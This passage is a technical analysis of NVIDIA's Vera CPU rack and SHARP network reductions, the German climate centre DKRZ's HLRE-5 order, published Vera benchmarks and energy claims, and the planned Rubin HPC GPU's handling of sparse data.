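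At 800 gigabits per second, the port can send one FP64 number in less than a tenth of a nanosecond. Getting a message from a program on one machine to a program on another takes a microsecond or more, over ten thousand times as long. An all-reduce takes about eight of these delays in a row, so faster ports barely shorten it.

### Letting the switches do the adding

SHARP (Scalable Hierarchical Aggregation and Reduction Protocol) moves the additions from the processors into the network switches. Software first arranges the switches in a tree. Each processor sends its number to its attached switch, which adds the numbers from all its processors and passes one subtotal up the tree. The top switch adds the subtotals and sends the result back down, and the lower switches copy it to every processor.

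If each of the 192 processors had its own port, one 144-port switch would be too small, but three could connect 64 processors each, with a fourth linking the three. With SHARP, each processor would send one message and receive one, instead of making the eight exchanges that recursive doubling needs. The advantage grows with the size of the machine. Two layers of 144-port switches can connect 10,368 ports at full speed, enough for 54 such racks. Recursive doubling needs 14 steps at that size, while SHARP still needs one trip up the tree and one down.

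The time saved depends on how often a program stops for a total. Suppose a pressure calculation takes 200 rounds per time step, with two all-reduces in each, and SHARP cuts each all-reduce from 12 microseconds to 3. These figures are illustrative. The 400 all-reduces would then take 1.2 milliseconds instead of 4.8. If the rest of the time step takes 50 milliseconds, the program finishes about 7% sooner. If the scientist spreads the same grid over enough processors to cut the rest to 5 milliseconds, SHARP saves about 37%.

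SHARP doesn't speed up the boundary exchange, because a processor needs its neighbours' individual values and not their sum. It doesn't speed up memory or arithmetic either, and it can't fix an uneven division of work. A switch has to wait for the last number, so if one processor is a millisecond late, all the others wait a millisecond. This happens easily in climate models, since a region in daylight or with heavy cloud can take longer to calculate than others. NVIDIA says SHARP reduces "the time processors spend coordinating their work", which is fair for programs with many all-reduces but too broad for simulations in general.

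The technique predates this rack. Slides from RIKEN's *FugakuNEXT 11th ApplicationSeminar* (2025) list an earlier version, SHARPv3, in JUPITER, a large German supercomputer that uses Quantum-2 switches, the generation before Quantum-X800.

### The German climate centre's order

NVIDIA's leading example of a customer is DKRZ, the German Climate Computing Center in Hamburg, which has chosen Vera for its next supercomputer, HLRE-5. DKRZ ordered HLRE-5 from Bull, a French manufacturer, and is not buying the rack that NVIDIA announced. The press release *BULL liefert neues HPC-System für die Klimaforschung am DKRZ* (2026) announced the order three weeks before the rack's launch.

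According to ServerNews' *В Германии появится суперкомпьютер на базе NVIDIA GB200 Grace Blackwell* (2026), Bull will build HLRE-5 on its liquid-cooled BullSequana XH3500 platform and connect it with Quantum-2 InfiniBand at up to 400 gigabits per second, half the speed of Quantum-X800. One part of HLRE-5 will consist of Vera CPUs, and the other will use NVIDIA's GB200, which combines Grace CPUs with Blackwell GPUs, the generation before Rubin. ServerNews gives no processor count or speed for either part, but it reports that HLRE-5 should be able to run two global climate simulations at once, each with cells 5 km wide.

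A grid that fine has about 20 million columns of air. Climate models usually divide the globe into patches and keep each column whole, so the amount of communication depends on the length of each patch's edge. With 192 processors, each patch would be roughly 326 by 326 columns, with just over 1% of them along the edge. With 3,840 processors, or twenty racks, each patch would shrink to about 73 by 73 columns, with more than 5% along the edge. A model of this size can therefore use many Veras before exchanging data between patches slows it seriously.

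The project costs €40 million, including five years of maintenance, and HLRE-5 is due to enter service in 2028. The Helmholtz Association, the Max Planck Society and the city of Hamburg are funding it, with support from the federal research ministry. The three funders had earlier signed a long-term agreement to keep DKRZ supplied with modern supercomputers. Before that, they renegotiated funding every five years, according to HZG's *High Performance Computer for Climate Research in Hamburg*.

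HLRE-5 will replace Levante, which DKRZ installed in 2021 and 2022. The two compare as follows:

| | Levante | HLRE-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Contract value | €32.5 million | €40 million, with five years' maintenance |
| CPUs | AMD EPYC, third generation | NVIDIA Vera |
| GPUs | NVIDIA A100, with GH200 added in 2025 | NVIDIA GB200 |
| InfiniBand speed | 100–200 gigabits per second | Up to 400 gigabits per second |
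| Main storage | 130 PB (planned) | 60 PB, plus 0.5 PB of flash |

The price of Levante comes from DKRZ's *Official signing* (2020), and its planned storage from DKRZ's *Delivery and installalition of Levante has started* (2021).

TOP500's *Levante* lists the machine's main CPU section with 352,000 cores, which makes 5,500 processors of 64 cores each. It reached 10.1 petaflops, or 10.1 quadrillion FP64 operations per second, on Linpack, a test that solves a large dense system of equations. That put it 196th in the world in November 2026. Its theoretical peak is 13.8 petaflops. At the 3 GHz assumed earlier, a rack of 192 Veras would have a peak of 1.2 petaflops, so matching Levante's peak would take more than eleven racks. Matching its memory bandwidth would take only five, because each of Levante's processors has a peak of about 205 GB/s, or 1,130 TB/s in total. Climate models tend to be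 limited by memory bandwidth, so five racks is probably the better estimate for DKRZ's work.

ServerNews reports that HLRE-5 will be used for complex climate modelling, some of it with AI, but neither ServerNews nor NVIDIA's announcement names the programs it will run. ICON is the most likely candidate, since researchers in Hamburg helped develop it and already run it at very fine resolution. Its atmosphere model works mostly with values from neighbouring cells, while its ocean model solves an equation for sea-surface height across the whole globe. SHARP would therefore help the ocean model more.

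Energy is the clearest reason for DKRZ's choice. Its call for tenders on TED, the European Union's procurement site, asked for an "energy-efficient" supercomputer, and ServerNews lists high energy efficiency as a benefit of the chosen design. DKRZ's building has been a constraint before. Its Levante supercomputer used more power than the machine it replaced and needed a new cooling system, as the centre's Thomas Ludwig explained in the abstract of a talk, *Levante*.

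But DKRZ's own experience also counts against relying on CPUs alone. An ICON simulation that used each machine's CPUs and GPUs together won an international award. In DKRZ's *Hamburg climate scientists receive international award for groundbreaking achievements*, Jan Frederik Engels, a scientist at the centre, says this took less than a quarter of the energy of a conventional CPU-only setup. That would explain why HLRE-5 also has a GPU section. The Vera section is presumably for the many climate programs, and parts of programs, that nobody has moved to GPUs. Changing to Arm should be fairly easy for DKRZ, because the GH200 chips it added to Levante in 2025 already contain Arm-based Grace CPUs.

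DKRZ's order shows that a centre with demanding simulations and a limited power supply expects Vera to suit part of its work. HLRE-5 won't enter production until 2028, so it is too early to argue, as 24/7 Wall St. does, that the order "validates the efficiency claims in a real production context". The order also provides little evidence about NVIDIA's rack or the Quantum-X800 network, because DKRZ is buying neither.

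### Who will sell the rack

Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro are to sell the complete platform, and the best available date is early 2027. HPE and Supermicro have a head start because they have already designed their own liquid-cooled Vera systems. Buyers who want a different mix of parts have other options, as DKRZ's contract with Bull shows. In June 2026, Bull, Dell, GIGABYTE, HPE and Supermicro announced dense systems that combine Vera with Rubin GPUs. NVIDIA also named the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre in Germany and two American centres, NERSC and Los Alamos National Laboratory, as users of the Vera Rubin platform. Their choice, like DKRZ's, is evidence of demand for Vera alongside GPUs, but it doesn't show demand for a rack without GPUs.

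## What the speed and energy tests show

NVIDIA's main evidence for Vera's speed in scientific work is a test with OpenFOAM, a fluid-dynamics program. NVIDIA reports that Vera had 1.9 times the performance and 2.4 times the performance per watt of an x86 system. Vera was also fast in independent tests, especially when memory was the limit, but AMD and Intel chips clearly beat it on some programs that do a lot of arithmetic.

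### What the OpenFOAM figures mean

Performance per watt is speed divided by power, so the two ratios together give the difference in power:

power ratio = 1.9 ÷ 2.4 = 0.79

Vera drew about 79% as much power as the x86 system. The energy for a job is power multiplied by time, and Vera needed only 1/1.9 of the time:

energy ratio = 0.79 ÷ 1.9 = 1 ÷ 2.4 = 0.42

If the x86 system draws 1,000 watts and takes an hour, it uses one kilowatt-hour. Vera would draw 792 watts for just under 32 minutes and use 0.42 kilowatt-hours, with most of the energy saving coming from the shorter run time.

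The subtitle of NVIDIA's release describes the competition only as "x86 CPUs", and 24/7 Wall St. calls it "existing solutions". Neither phrase identifies the chip, the number of processors in each server, the size of the simulation or the method of measuring power, all of which affect the result. For example, a small simulation might fit in the cache of a large x86 chip, which would remove most of Vera's advantage.

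Vera's advantage in performance per watt depends on which components the tester counts, because its memory uses much less power than the x86 chip's. Suppose both processors draw 450 watts and Vera is 1.9 times as fast. If the tester counts only the processors, Vera's performance per watt is also 1.9 times as high. Adding 30 watts of memory for Vera and 100 for the x86 chip, roughly in line with NVIDIA's estimates, raises the ratio to 2.2. Adding another 200 watts to each side for fans, drives and power supplies lowers it to 2.1.

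The power limit also affects how much energy a job uses. A memory-bound program often loses little speed when a lower limit slows the cores, because they were already waiting for data. In a hypothetical example, a processor finishes a job in 100 seconds at 450 watts, using 45 kilojoules. At 300 watts, it might take 105 seconds and use 31.5 kilojoules, or 30% less. x86 chips also have adjustable limits, so a fair energy test would compare each processor at its best setting.

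### Why the choice of program matters

OpenFOAM suits Vera because it does little arithmetic for each number it fetches from memory. Moore and colleagues ran the large version of a standard OpenFOAM test case, which simulates air flowing around a motorcycle. Vera was 2.20 times as fast as Grace and had 2.42 times the measured memory bandwidth, so most of the extra bandwidth translated into speed.

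If memory bandwidth were the only limit, the peak figures would predict Vera's speed against any other processor:

| x86 processor | Memory | Peak bandwidth | Expected speed of Vera |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD EPYC 9755 (Turin) | DDR5 | 614 GB/s | 2.0 times |
| Intel Xeon 6980P (Granite Rapids) | MRDIMM | 845 GB/s | 1.5 times |
| AMD EPYC 9996 (Venice) | MRDIMM | 1.6 TB/s | 0.75 times |

NVIDIA's figure of 1.9 is close to the one in the first row, so the x86 system probably had ordinary DDR5 memory. The EPYC 9755 is a reasonable guess for its processor, because NVIDIA also compared Vera with that chip in general processor tests that ServeTheHome describes. A laboratory choosing between Vera and a Xeon with MRDIMMs should expect a smaller lead for Vera than NVIDIA reports, and no lead over Venice on a program like this.

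Vera can fall behind an x86 chip when a program is compute-bound. Vera's 88 cores can do 1,056 FP64 multiply-and-add steps per clock cycle, while the 128 cores of an EPYC 9755 can do 2,048. The EPYC also runs at a higher clock speed.

The Bristol team's clearest example is miniBUDE, a small program that predicts how two molecules fit together. It keeps nearly all its data in the fastest cache, so memory bandwidth hardly matters. AMD's chip ran it 2.38 times as fast as Vera. Vera's vector units are narrower, so each core issued almost four times as many instructions. Vera also completed more instructions per clock cycle, which made up for about half of the difference.

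If Vera still drew 79% of the x86 chip's power on such a program, it would have only 0.42 ÷ 0.79 = 0.53 times the performance per watt and would need almost twice as much energy for the same job. This is a rough estimate because power varies from program to program, but a laboratory that mostly runs such programs would learn little from NVIDIA's factor of 2.4.

### Tuning for the Olympus core

NVIDIA presented its tuning results for the Olympus core at SC26. Shilov reports a gain of "nearly 39%", which is the largest gain rather than a typical one. Readers can't tell from the figure alone which program, compiler settings or libraries were involved.

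A percentage like this also depends on the baseline. In the Bristol team's Fourier-transform test, running two threads per core initially caused a 39% slowdown. The team then changed one setting, reducing the size of the blocks in which the program handles its data from 32 to 8, and two threads gave a 13% gain over one thread per core. Compared with two threads using the larger blocks, the gain was about 85%.

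OpenFOAM probably has less to gain from tuning than most programs. The Bristol team got its 2.20-fold speedup over Grace with GCC, a free general-purpose compiler, and the standard setting for Olympus. Vera already sustains 89% of its peak memory bandwidth, so better arithmetic code can't speed up a memory-bound loop much. Programs such as CASTEP, which spends much of its time multiplying matrices, have more to gain. Moore and colleagues used the same open-source mathematical libraries on all four chips, and those libraries had no special version for Vera. They expect NVIDIA's own library to improve the CASTEP result.

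AMD and Intel also offer tuned libraries, so a fair comparison would use either the best software or ordinary software on both sides. It is unclear whether NVIDIA did either for OpenFOAM. In the worst case, Vera's result would include a 39% gain from tuning and the x86 result would include none. Without that gain, Vera's lead would be about 1.4 times (1.9 ÷ 1.39). The bandwidth figures make a gain that large unlikely, but NVIDIA could settle the question by publishing its build settings.

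Even the Bristol team's even-handed approach had problems, and several of them hurt the x86 chips:

- The tool that built the six scientific applications had no entry for Intel's Granite Rapids, so it used settings for Sapphire Rapids, an earlier generation.
- In miniBUDE, the compiler chose 256-bit vector instructions for Intel's chip, which can handle 512 bits. Intel's result was therefore well below what the hardware could do.
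- In a test meant to measure arithmetic speed, the Intel and AMD chips were busy only 53% and 61% of the time, compared with 99% for Vera. The team could not find the cause.

These problems may have made Vera look better in some tests than it would have with equal tuning. But programmers have spent many more years optimising scientific software for x86 than for Arm. GROMACS, for example, still ran faster on Vera with an older set of Arm vector instructions than with the newer one.

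### The Bristol results

Moore and colleagues compared one Vera, limited to 450 watts, with one Grace and with 96-core AMD and Intel chips in servers rented from Amazon. They ran small test programs and six applications common in British science. For Vera, the table shows the faster result from using one or two threads per core, except for WRF, where it shows the result with one.

| Program | What it calculates | Result |
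|---|---|---|
| miniBUDE | How two molecules fit together | AMD 2.38 times as fast as Vera |
| GROMACS | Motion of molecules | Intel 1.65 times as fast as Vera |
| CASTEP | Properties of materials | Intel 1.64 times as fast as Vera, AMD 1.14 times |
| NAS CG, large version | Equations with a sparse matrix | AMD 1.22 times as fast as Vera |
| WRF, steps without radiation | Weather | Vera 1.16 times as fast as Intel |
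| CP2K, forces only | Motion of atoms in a mineral | Vera 1.31 times as fast as Intel, 1.63 times as AMD |
| Average of the six applications | | Vera 1.10 times as fast as Intel |

The average is a geometric mean, which multiplies the six ratios and takes the sixth root, so one very high result has less influence than in an ordinary average. Vera's average lead over Intel is 10%, far smaller than its 90% lead in NVIDIA's OpenFOAM test. Much of Intel's average comes from its results in GROMACS and CASTEP, which laboratories can also run on GPUs.

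The CG result is surprising because programs with sparse matrices are usually limited by memory. A core translates each address in a program into a physical location in memory, and it keeps recent translations in a small table. On the large version of CG, Vera failed to find a translation in that table about 95 times as often per operation as AMD's chip. Vera was faster on a smaller version. A program can therefore be limited by memory for reasons other than bandwidth, and Vera's bandwidth doesn't help such a program.

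The study has some weaknesses as a guide to buying. Moore and colleagues ran each application only once per configuration, so they could not estimate how much the results vary from run to run. This makes differences of around 10% unreliable, though it matters little for twofold differences. AMD's Turin chip reached just over half its peak memory bandwidth, possibly because Amazon's server had slower memory or fewer modules than the chip supports. If so, a Turin server with better memory would run memory-bound programs faster. The team did not measure power, so the study can't confirm NVIDIA's energy claim.

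### Phoronix and Tom's Hardware

Phoronix, a website that tests hardware on Linux, published the first outside results in May 2026. They were not fully independent, because NVIDIA selected the tests and invited Phoronix to run them at its headquarters, according to Tom's Hardware. On average, Vera was 10% faster than AMD's EPYC 9575F, a 64-core chip built for high clock speeds. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Vera CPU With 88 Olympus “Arm” Cores Outperforms AMD EPYC* reports that Vera was 55% faster than Intel's 128-core Xeon 6980P and that the tests included no figures for performance per watt. The programs were common Linux benchmarks, such as compiling the Linux kernel, which NVIDIA says Vera did in 20 seconds.

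Phoronix's second round of tests, in October, is more useful because it covered scientific programs, including OpenFOAM and WRF, and measured power. ServerNews' *NVIDIA Vera показал превосходство над чипами AMD и Intel в HPC-бенчмарках* (2026) reports that all the servers had two processors and that the x86 machines had a module in every memory channel. The Xeon server had the faster MRDIMMs.

| Two-processor server | Total cores | Memory | Highest clock speed | Average processor power |
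|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Vera | 176 | 1,536 GB LPDDR5X | 3.2–3.3 GHz | 842 W |
| AMD EPYC 9575F | 128 | 1,536 GB DDR5 | 5.0 GHz | Slightly above Vera |
| AMD EPYC 9755 | 256 | 1,536 GB DDR5 | 4.3 GHz | Similar to Vera |
| Intel Xeon 6980P | 256 | 1,536 GB MRDIMM | 3.9 GHz | Close to 1,000 W |

Vera had the best geometric mean of the four and did especially well on tests that need high memory bandwidth. ServerNews does not give the size of its lead. Since none of the others used clearly less power, Vera probably also had the best average performance per watt. That supports NVIDIA's claim that Vera is more energy-efficient, but not the factor of 2.4.

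The power readings fit NVIDIA's OpenFOAM figures less well. If two Veras draw 842 watts and that is 79% of the x86 figure, the x86 pair must draw about 1,064 watts. None of the x86 pairs averaged that much in Phoronix's tests. Memory could explain part of the difference. NVIDIA estimates that memory draws roughly 35 watts per Vera and 100 per x86 processor. If those estimates are added to the Phoronix readings, the Vera pair would draw about 88% as much as the EPYC 9755 pair. NVIDIA may also have used a lower power limit for Vera or an x86 chip that draws more power.

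The two Vera processors together peaked at 1,044 watts, or 522 each, well above the 450 watts at the top of Vera's official range. If all 192 processors in a rack reached that peak at once, they would draw about 100 kilowatts, rather than the 86 kilowatts they would draw at the official maximum. NVIDIA may enforce a stricter limit in the rack, but a laboratory planning its power supply should ask whether it does.

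Tom's Hardware tested Vera on its own server in October. In *Benchmarking Nvidia's Vera CPU for the data center*, Jake Roach highlights "unmatched memory bandwidth" and the best results of any chip in Python, a language that is common in research but does not usually perform the heavy calculations in a large simulation. The bandwidth result agrees with Bristol's. Laboratories can now also run their own tests, because Oracle has begun renting out Vera servers without GPUs (Roach, 2026, *Nvidia and Oracle bring Vera CPU instances online in multi-gigawatt deployment*). A laboratory would learn more from a week of testing its own programs than from any published average.

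### The newest x86 chips

All these tests used x86 chips from the generation before Venice and Diamond Rapids, which Moore and colleagues name as the next chips to compare with Vera.

The performance figures for Venice so far are AMD's own estimates. Based on internal tests and a SPEC benchmark of integer programs, AMD expects the 256-core version to have about 1.7 times the performance of its 192-core EPYC 9965. In the same comparison, AMD assumes that Vera is about 1.63 times as fast as Grace. The Bristol team measured a larger gain of 1.89 times on scientific applications, so AMD's assumption may be too low for this kind of work. Integer tests also involve little of the floating-point arithmetic that simulations rely on, and they put less strain on memory. For memory-bound programs, the bandwidth figures are a better basis for forecasting than AMD's estimate, and they favour Venice.

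NVIDIA has also published energy comparisons for AI agents. In *Vera Delivers the Best of Both Worlds*, Coutand (2026) reports that a 100-megawatt data centre could support 1.6 times as many agents per watt with Vera as with the fastest x86 chip. Coutand also claims that Vera runs each agent twice as fast as the most energy-efficient x86 chip, but gives no energy ratio for that comparison, only "leading energy efficiency". The advantage per watt therefore depends on which x86 chip NVIDIA picks. A ratio for agents also can't be applied to fluid dynamics, because agents run many small, mostly independent tasks.

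### Science per joule

On 18 November 2026, two days after the launch, NVIDIA proposed a measure called science per joule. Its argument is that a computing centre with a fixed power budget needs every joule to produce useful scientific work. In general form, such a measure is:

science per joule = useful scientific output ÷ energy used

The output measured per megajoule could be days of simulated weather, nanoseconds of molecular motion or finished airflow calculations. A watt is one joule per second, so two Veras at Phoronix's average of 842 watts use about 3.03 megajoules in an hour. If they simulate ten days of weather in that time, they produce 3.3 simulated days per megajoule.

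When two machines run the same job, science per joule is equivalent to performance per watt. By NVIDIA's figures, Vera produces 2.4 times as much OpenFOAM science per joule as the x86 system. The measure becomes more useful when the software changes. Supercomputer rankings usually measure efficiency in arithmetic operations per watt. If a programmer finds a method that needs half as many operations, science per joule doubles, even though operations per watt may not increase.

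Before NVIDIA's post, Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) in Tennessee had already used a "science-per-energy" measure in a study of GPUs. The study, Godoy (2025), covers two NVIDIA systems and one from AMD. The researchers read each GPU's power as often as every millisecond and added up the readings to get the energy. On the NVIDIA GPUs, doing part of the work in lower precision saved 6% to 25% of the energy in a materials program and up to 45% in an astrophysics program. A 45% saving means 1.8 times as much science per joule. The AMD hardware showed no such benefit.

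Scientific output per joule can't be compared between a climate centre and a chemistry laboratory, because simulated days and nanoseconds of molecular motion have no common unit. The measure is also easy to inflate within one field. Doubling the horizontal width of a climate model's cells leaves a quarter as many cells and allows time steps twice as long, which cuts the work to about an eighth. The machine then simulates roughly eight times as many days per joule, but in much less detail. A comparison is fair only if both machines run the same model at the same resolution and reach the same accuracy.

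## The Rubin HPC GPU and scattered data

Nobody can test Rubin HPC yet, because NVIDIA doesn't expect to ship it until 2028. The company has said a single GPU will have more than 50,000 CUDA cores, "sparse data acceleration" and the seventh generation of NVLink, its direct link between GPUs. It hasn't published most of the other figures a laboratory would need. The table compares what is known with NVIDIA's published specifications for the current Rubin GPU.

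| | Rubin | Rubin HPC |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA cores | 28,672 | More than 50,000 |
| Memory | 288 GB | Not disclosed |
| Memory bandwidth | 19.2 TB/s | Not disclosed |
| FP64 speed | 33 trillion operations per second | Not disclosed |
| NVLink | Sixth generation, 3 TB/s | Seventh generation, speed not disclosed |
| Support for sparse data | A fixed pattern for AI models | Announced, method not disclosed |
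| Availability | Now | 2028 |

NVIDIA hasn't given a power figure or a price for Rubin HPC either. Its one performance claim, "3x the performance of NVIDIA Blackwell", comes from a social-media post quoted in *NVIDIA Reveals Rubin HPC GPU With NVLink 7* (Lilly, 2026). The post doesn't specify a program, number format or method of measurement.

NVIDIA's factor of three compares Rubin HPC with Blackwell, the generation before Rubin, so it also overstates the gain over a GPU that a laboratory can buy today. Blackwell's memory bandwidth is about 8 TB/s, so the current Rubin should already run memory-bound programs about 2.4 times as fast as Blackwell. If NVIDIA's factor applies to these programs, Rubin HPC would be about 1.25 times as fast as Rubin. If it applies to something else, such as arithmetic speed, nobody outside the company can work out the gain for memory-bound programs.

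### Multiplying a sparse matrix by a vector

NVIDIA justifies the chip by arguing that extra cores do little to help a program that spends its time collecting scattered values. The standard example is multiplying a sparse matrix by a vector, which the conjugate gradient method does once per iteration.

Each row of such a matrix belongs to one cell of the grid. The nonzero numbers in the row describe how the cell depends on itself and its neighbours. In a three-dimensional grid of a million cells, a row might have seven nonzeros and 999,993 zeros. Storing the whole matrix in FP64 would take 8 TB, so programmers store only the nonzeros and their positions, which takes less than 90 MB.

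A matrix with four rows is enough to show the method:

```
5  0  0  2
0  3  0  0
0  0  4  1
6  0  0  7
```

The most common format turns it into three lists:

| List | Contents |
|---|---|
| Values | 5, 2, 3, 4, 1, 6, 7 |
| Column numbers | 1, 4, 2, 3, 4, 1, 4 |
| Row starts | 1, 3, 4, 6, 8 |

The third list gives the position at which each row begins in the other two, and the final 8 marks the end. Suppose the vector is (10, 20, 30, 40). The processor calculates the first element of the result as follows:

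1. It reads the first two row starts, 1 and 3, so the first row consists of entries 1 and 2.
2. It reads the value 5 and the column number 1, fetches the first element of the vector, and multiplies: 5 × 10 = 50.
3. It reads the value 2 and the column number 4, fetches the fourth element, and multiplies: 2 × 40 = 80.
4. It adds the two products and writes 130.

The other rows give 60, 160 and 340 in the same way. The processor reads the values and column numbers from beginning to end, which suits any memory system. But it has to jump around the vector, in this example reading elements 1, 4, 2, 3, 4, 1 and 4. With a real matrix, the jumps can span gigabytes.

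Each nonzero takes two operations, one multiplication and one addition. It also takes at least 12 bytes of traffic, eight for the value and four for the column number. By the roofline formula, the current Rubin GPU's memory therefore limits the multiplication to:

19.2 trillion bytes per second ÷ 12 bytes × 2 operations = 3.2 trillion operations per second

That limit is a tenth of the GPU's FP64 speed, so at least nine tenths of its arithmetic capacity goes unused. A chip with 50,000 cores and the same memory would have the same limit.

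NVIDIA originally specified a bandwidth of 22 TB/s for Rubin, which would raise the limit to 3.7 trillion operations per second. It lowered the bandwidth figure in the autumn of 2026 (Amir, 2026, *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*).

### Fetching 32 bytes to use eight

The 12-byte figure leaves out the vector. That is reasonable when the vector fits in the GPU's cache, because the GPU then fetches each element from memory once and reuses it. A vector with a million elements takes 8 MB and fits easily, but one with a billion takes 8 GB, which is too large for the cache of any current GPU.

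NVIDIA's GPUs fetch data from memory in pieces of 32 bytes, enough for four FP64 numbers. If a program needs one number and the three beside it are of no use before the cache discards them, three quarters of that traffic is waste. The cost per nonzero depends on how the program's jumps fall:

| Vector elements | Bytes per nonzero | Limit on the current Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Already in the cache | 12 | 3.2 trillion operations per second |
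| Fetched with no waste | 20 | 1.9 trillion |
| Fetched 32 bytes at a time, 8 used | 44 | 0.9 trillion |

Most real matrices fall between the table's first and last rows. Programmers can move a matrix up the table by renumbering the cells so that neighbours in the grid are also close together in memory. This works well for a regular mesh around an aircraft wing, but much less well for a network of linked genes, where almost any element may depend on any other.

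Delay is a separate problem. The processor can't fetch the vector element until the column number has arrived, so each nonzero needs two trips to memory, one after the other. GPUs switch to other threads during the wait, but this takes a great many threads. If a trip takes 800 nanoseconds, the GPU must have about 15 MB in transit at all times to sustain 19.2 TB/s, or 480,000 fetches of 32 bytes. Recent NVIDIA GPUs can hold 2,048 threads in each processing unit. If Rubin does too, its 224 units can hold about 459,000 threads, slightly too few if each waits for one fetch at a time. Threads can have several fetches under way at once, which helps, but a program with too little parallel work will leave some of the bandwidth unused.

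Uneven rows also slow the computation. If each thread in a group of 32 takes one row, and one row has a thousand nonzeros while the rest have seven, 31 threads finish early and wait.

### Stencils, sorting and reductions

TechSpot reports that NVIDIA's sparse data acceleration is also meant for stencils, sorting and reductions. All three move a lot of data relative to the arithmetic they do, but they access it in different patterns.

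A stencil updates each cell from a fixed set of neighbours, as in the heated rod. The program needs no column numbers because it can calculate where the neighbours are. In a cube with 1,000 cells along each side, a cell's neighbours lie 8 bytes, 8,000 bytes or 8 million bytes away in memory, depending on the direction. If the cache keeps the values between uses, the program moves 16 bytes per cell, reading one number and writing one. If it doesn't, the program reads seven numbers for every one it writes, which raises the total to 64 bytes. Programmers avoid this by working through the grid in small blocks, though the best block size varies between GPUs.

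Simulations use sorting to group related items, such as particles in the same cell. Radix sort, a common method, sorts 64-bit numbers eight bits at a time, so it takes eight passes. Each pass reads every number and writes it to one of 256 regions of memory. The eight passes move 128 bytes per number, so the current Rubin could sort at most 150 billion numbers per second. The writes are scattered and cause the same waste as scattered reads.

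A reduction combines many numbers into one, such as a sum or a maximum. Adding up one long list is easy for a GPU, since it reads the list in order. Reductions are harder when thousands of threads add to many separate totals, such as the electric charge in each cell of a plasma simulation. If two threads update the same total at the same time, one has to wait, or the program may lose an addition.

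### How hardware could help

The current Rubin GPU already supports one kind of sparsity. NVIDIA's engineering post about that GPU describes a format that keeps at most two nonzero values in every group of four. The GPU uses it to reduce the work in attention, the step in which an AI model compares the parts of its input with one another. The pattern is so regular that the next value's rough position is always known, and the format cuts the arithmetic by at most half. A simulation matrix with seven nonzeros in a row of a million is sparse in a different sense. It doesn't fit this pattern, and the format wouldn't help with fetching elements of the vector.

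Deutscher correctly explains sparse data as data with many zeros, such as a telescope image of mostly empty sky. The zeros take no memory or computing time once a program stops storing them, but the remaining values are slow to process because their positions are irregular. NVIDIA seems to intend Rubin HPC to address this problem, judging by its account of programs that collect scattered values.

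NVIDIA has not explained its method. Engineers have several known options:

- A larger cache would hold more of the vector, so fewer jumps would reach memory.
- A dedicated unit could read the column numbers ahead of time, fetch the matching elements and hand them to the cores as a tidy list. Vera's graph prefetcher does something similar for a CPU. The current Rubin has a unit for copying blocks of data, the Tensor Memory Accelerator, which NVIDIA could extend for this.
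- Compressed column numbers would cut traffic. Storing each one in two bytes instead of four would reduce the minimum from 12 bytes to 10 and raise the limit by 20%.
- Circuits close to the memory could add numbers to running totals there, which would save moving each total to a core and back.

Smaller fetches are hard to provide because the GPU's memory chips deliver data in bursts of 32 bytes. Requesting only eight bytes would reduce traffic inside the GPU but would barely reduce the amount of data read from memory.

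In the worst case in the table above, perfect hardware that removed only the waste would cut the traffic per nonzero from 44 bytes to 20, making the multiplication 2.2 times as fast at the same memory bandwidth. If it also kept the whole vector on the chip, the traffic would fall to 12 bytes and the multiplication would be 3.7 times as fast. A matrix whose vector already fits in the cache would gain nothing from either improvement.

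The method also determines who benefits, because a larger cache speeds up existing programs without changes, while a special unit usually needs new instructions. Most scientists get these through libraries. According to ServerNews' *NVIDIA анонсировала ускоритель Rubin HPC для моделирования и обработки данных* (2026), NVIDIA plans to support the chip with its CUDA-X libraries, which contain tuned versions of common algorithms. A laboratory with its own sparse routines may have to replace them to get the full gain.

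### What 50,000 cores suggest about the design

The current Rubin has 28,672 CUDA cores, divided among 224 streaming multiprocessors. Each multiprocessor is a unit of 128 cores that share a scheduler and a small, fast memory. A GPU with more than 50,000 cores would have at least 74% more than the current Rubin, TechSpot calculates. At 128 cores per unit, it would need at least 391 units.

Rubin's units sit on two dies, each already about as large as chipmaking machines can print in one exposure, so NVIDIA can't make them much bigger. If every die had 112 working units, as Rubin's do on average, three dies would provide 43,008 cores and four would provide 57,344. This is probably why Kampman writes that the core count "implies four-die layout". Four dies with some units switched off would fit "more than 50,000" well, and manufacturers routinely switch off defective units.

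But the inference assumes that NVIDIA will reuse Rubin's units. By 2028 NVIDIA could use a manufacturing process that fits more circuits into the same area. It could also replace some of the Tensor Cores, the matrix circuits that serve mainly AI, with CUDA cores. TechSpot notes that NVIDIA's picture of the chip does not appear to show several dies, although pictures released two years before a product are weak evidence. NVIDIA's phrase "on a single GPU" doesn't rule out several dies, because NVIDIA also counts the two-die Rubin as one GPU.

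The memory is even less certain, though NVIDIA describes Rubin HPC as a "balanced design" in which data movement grows along with computing power. Rubin has about 0.67 GB/s of memory bandwidth per CUDA core. Keeping that ratio with 50,000 cores would take 33.5 TB/s, which would raise the limit for the sparse multiplication from 3.2 to about 5.6 trillion operations per second.

SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, says the current Rubin has eight stacks of memory, which works out to 2.4 TB/s per stack. At that speed, Rubin HPC would need 14 stacks to reach 33.5 TB/s. With eight, each stack would have to be about 1.74 times as fast. More stacks need more room around the edges of the processor, so a count well above eight would itself suggest more dies. This all assumes a strict reading of "balanced", and NVIDIA may have meant something looser.

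### The seventh generation of NVLink

When a simulation is too large for one GPU, the matrix and the vector have to be spread over several, and some of the scattered values lie in another GPU's memory. NVLink carries those requests. NVIDIA has raised its speed with each recent generation:

| NVLink generation | GPU | Speed per GPU, both directions |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth | Hopper | 900 GB/s |
| Fifth | Blackwell | 1.8 TB/s |
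| Sixth | Rubin | 3 TB/s |
| Seventh | Rubin HPC | Not disclosed |

A Rubin GPU can receive 1.5 TB/s from other GPUs, about a thirteenth of what it can read from its own memory. That is still 15 times as much as a current-generation InfiniBand port can deliver.

Some coverage of Rubin HPC still gives 3.6 TB/s for sixth-generation NVLink, which was NVIDIA's target until the autumn. ServerNews expects the same speed from the seventh generation, based on earlier reports. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia demonstrates Rubin Ultra tray* also describes the earlier plan, in which the new switch would keep the old one's speed but connect 144 GPUs in a rack instead of 72. If NVIDIA delivers 3.6 TB/s, Rubin HPC will have a link 20% faster than Rubin's but 74% more cores, which would not be strictly balanced. A scientific system that connects only four GPUs by NVLink would also gain nothing from a switch that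 can connect more.

### How firm the plans are

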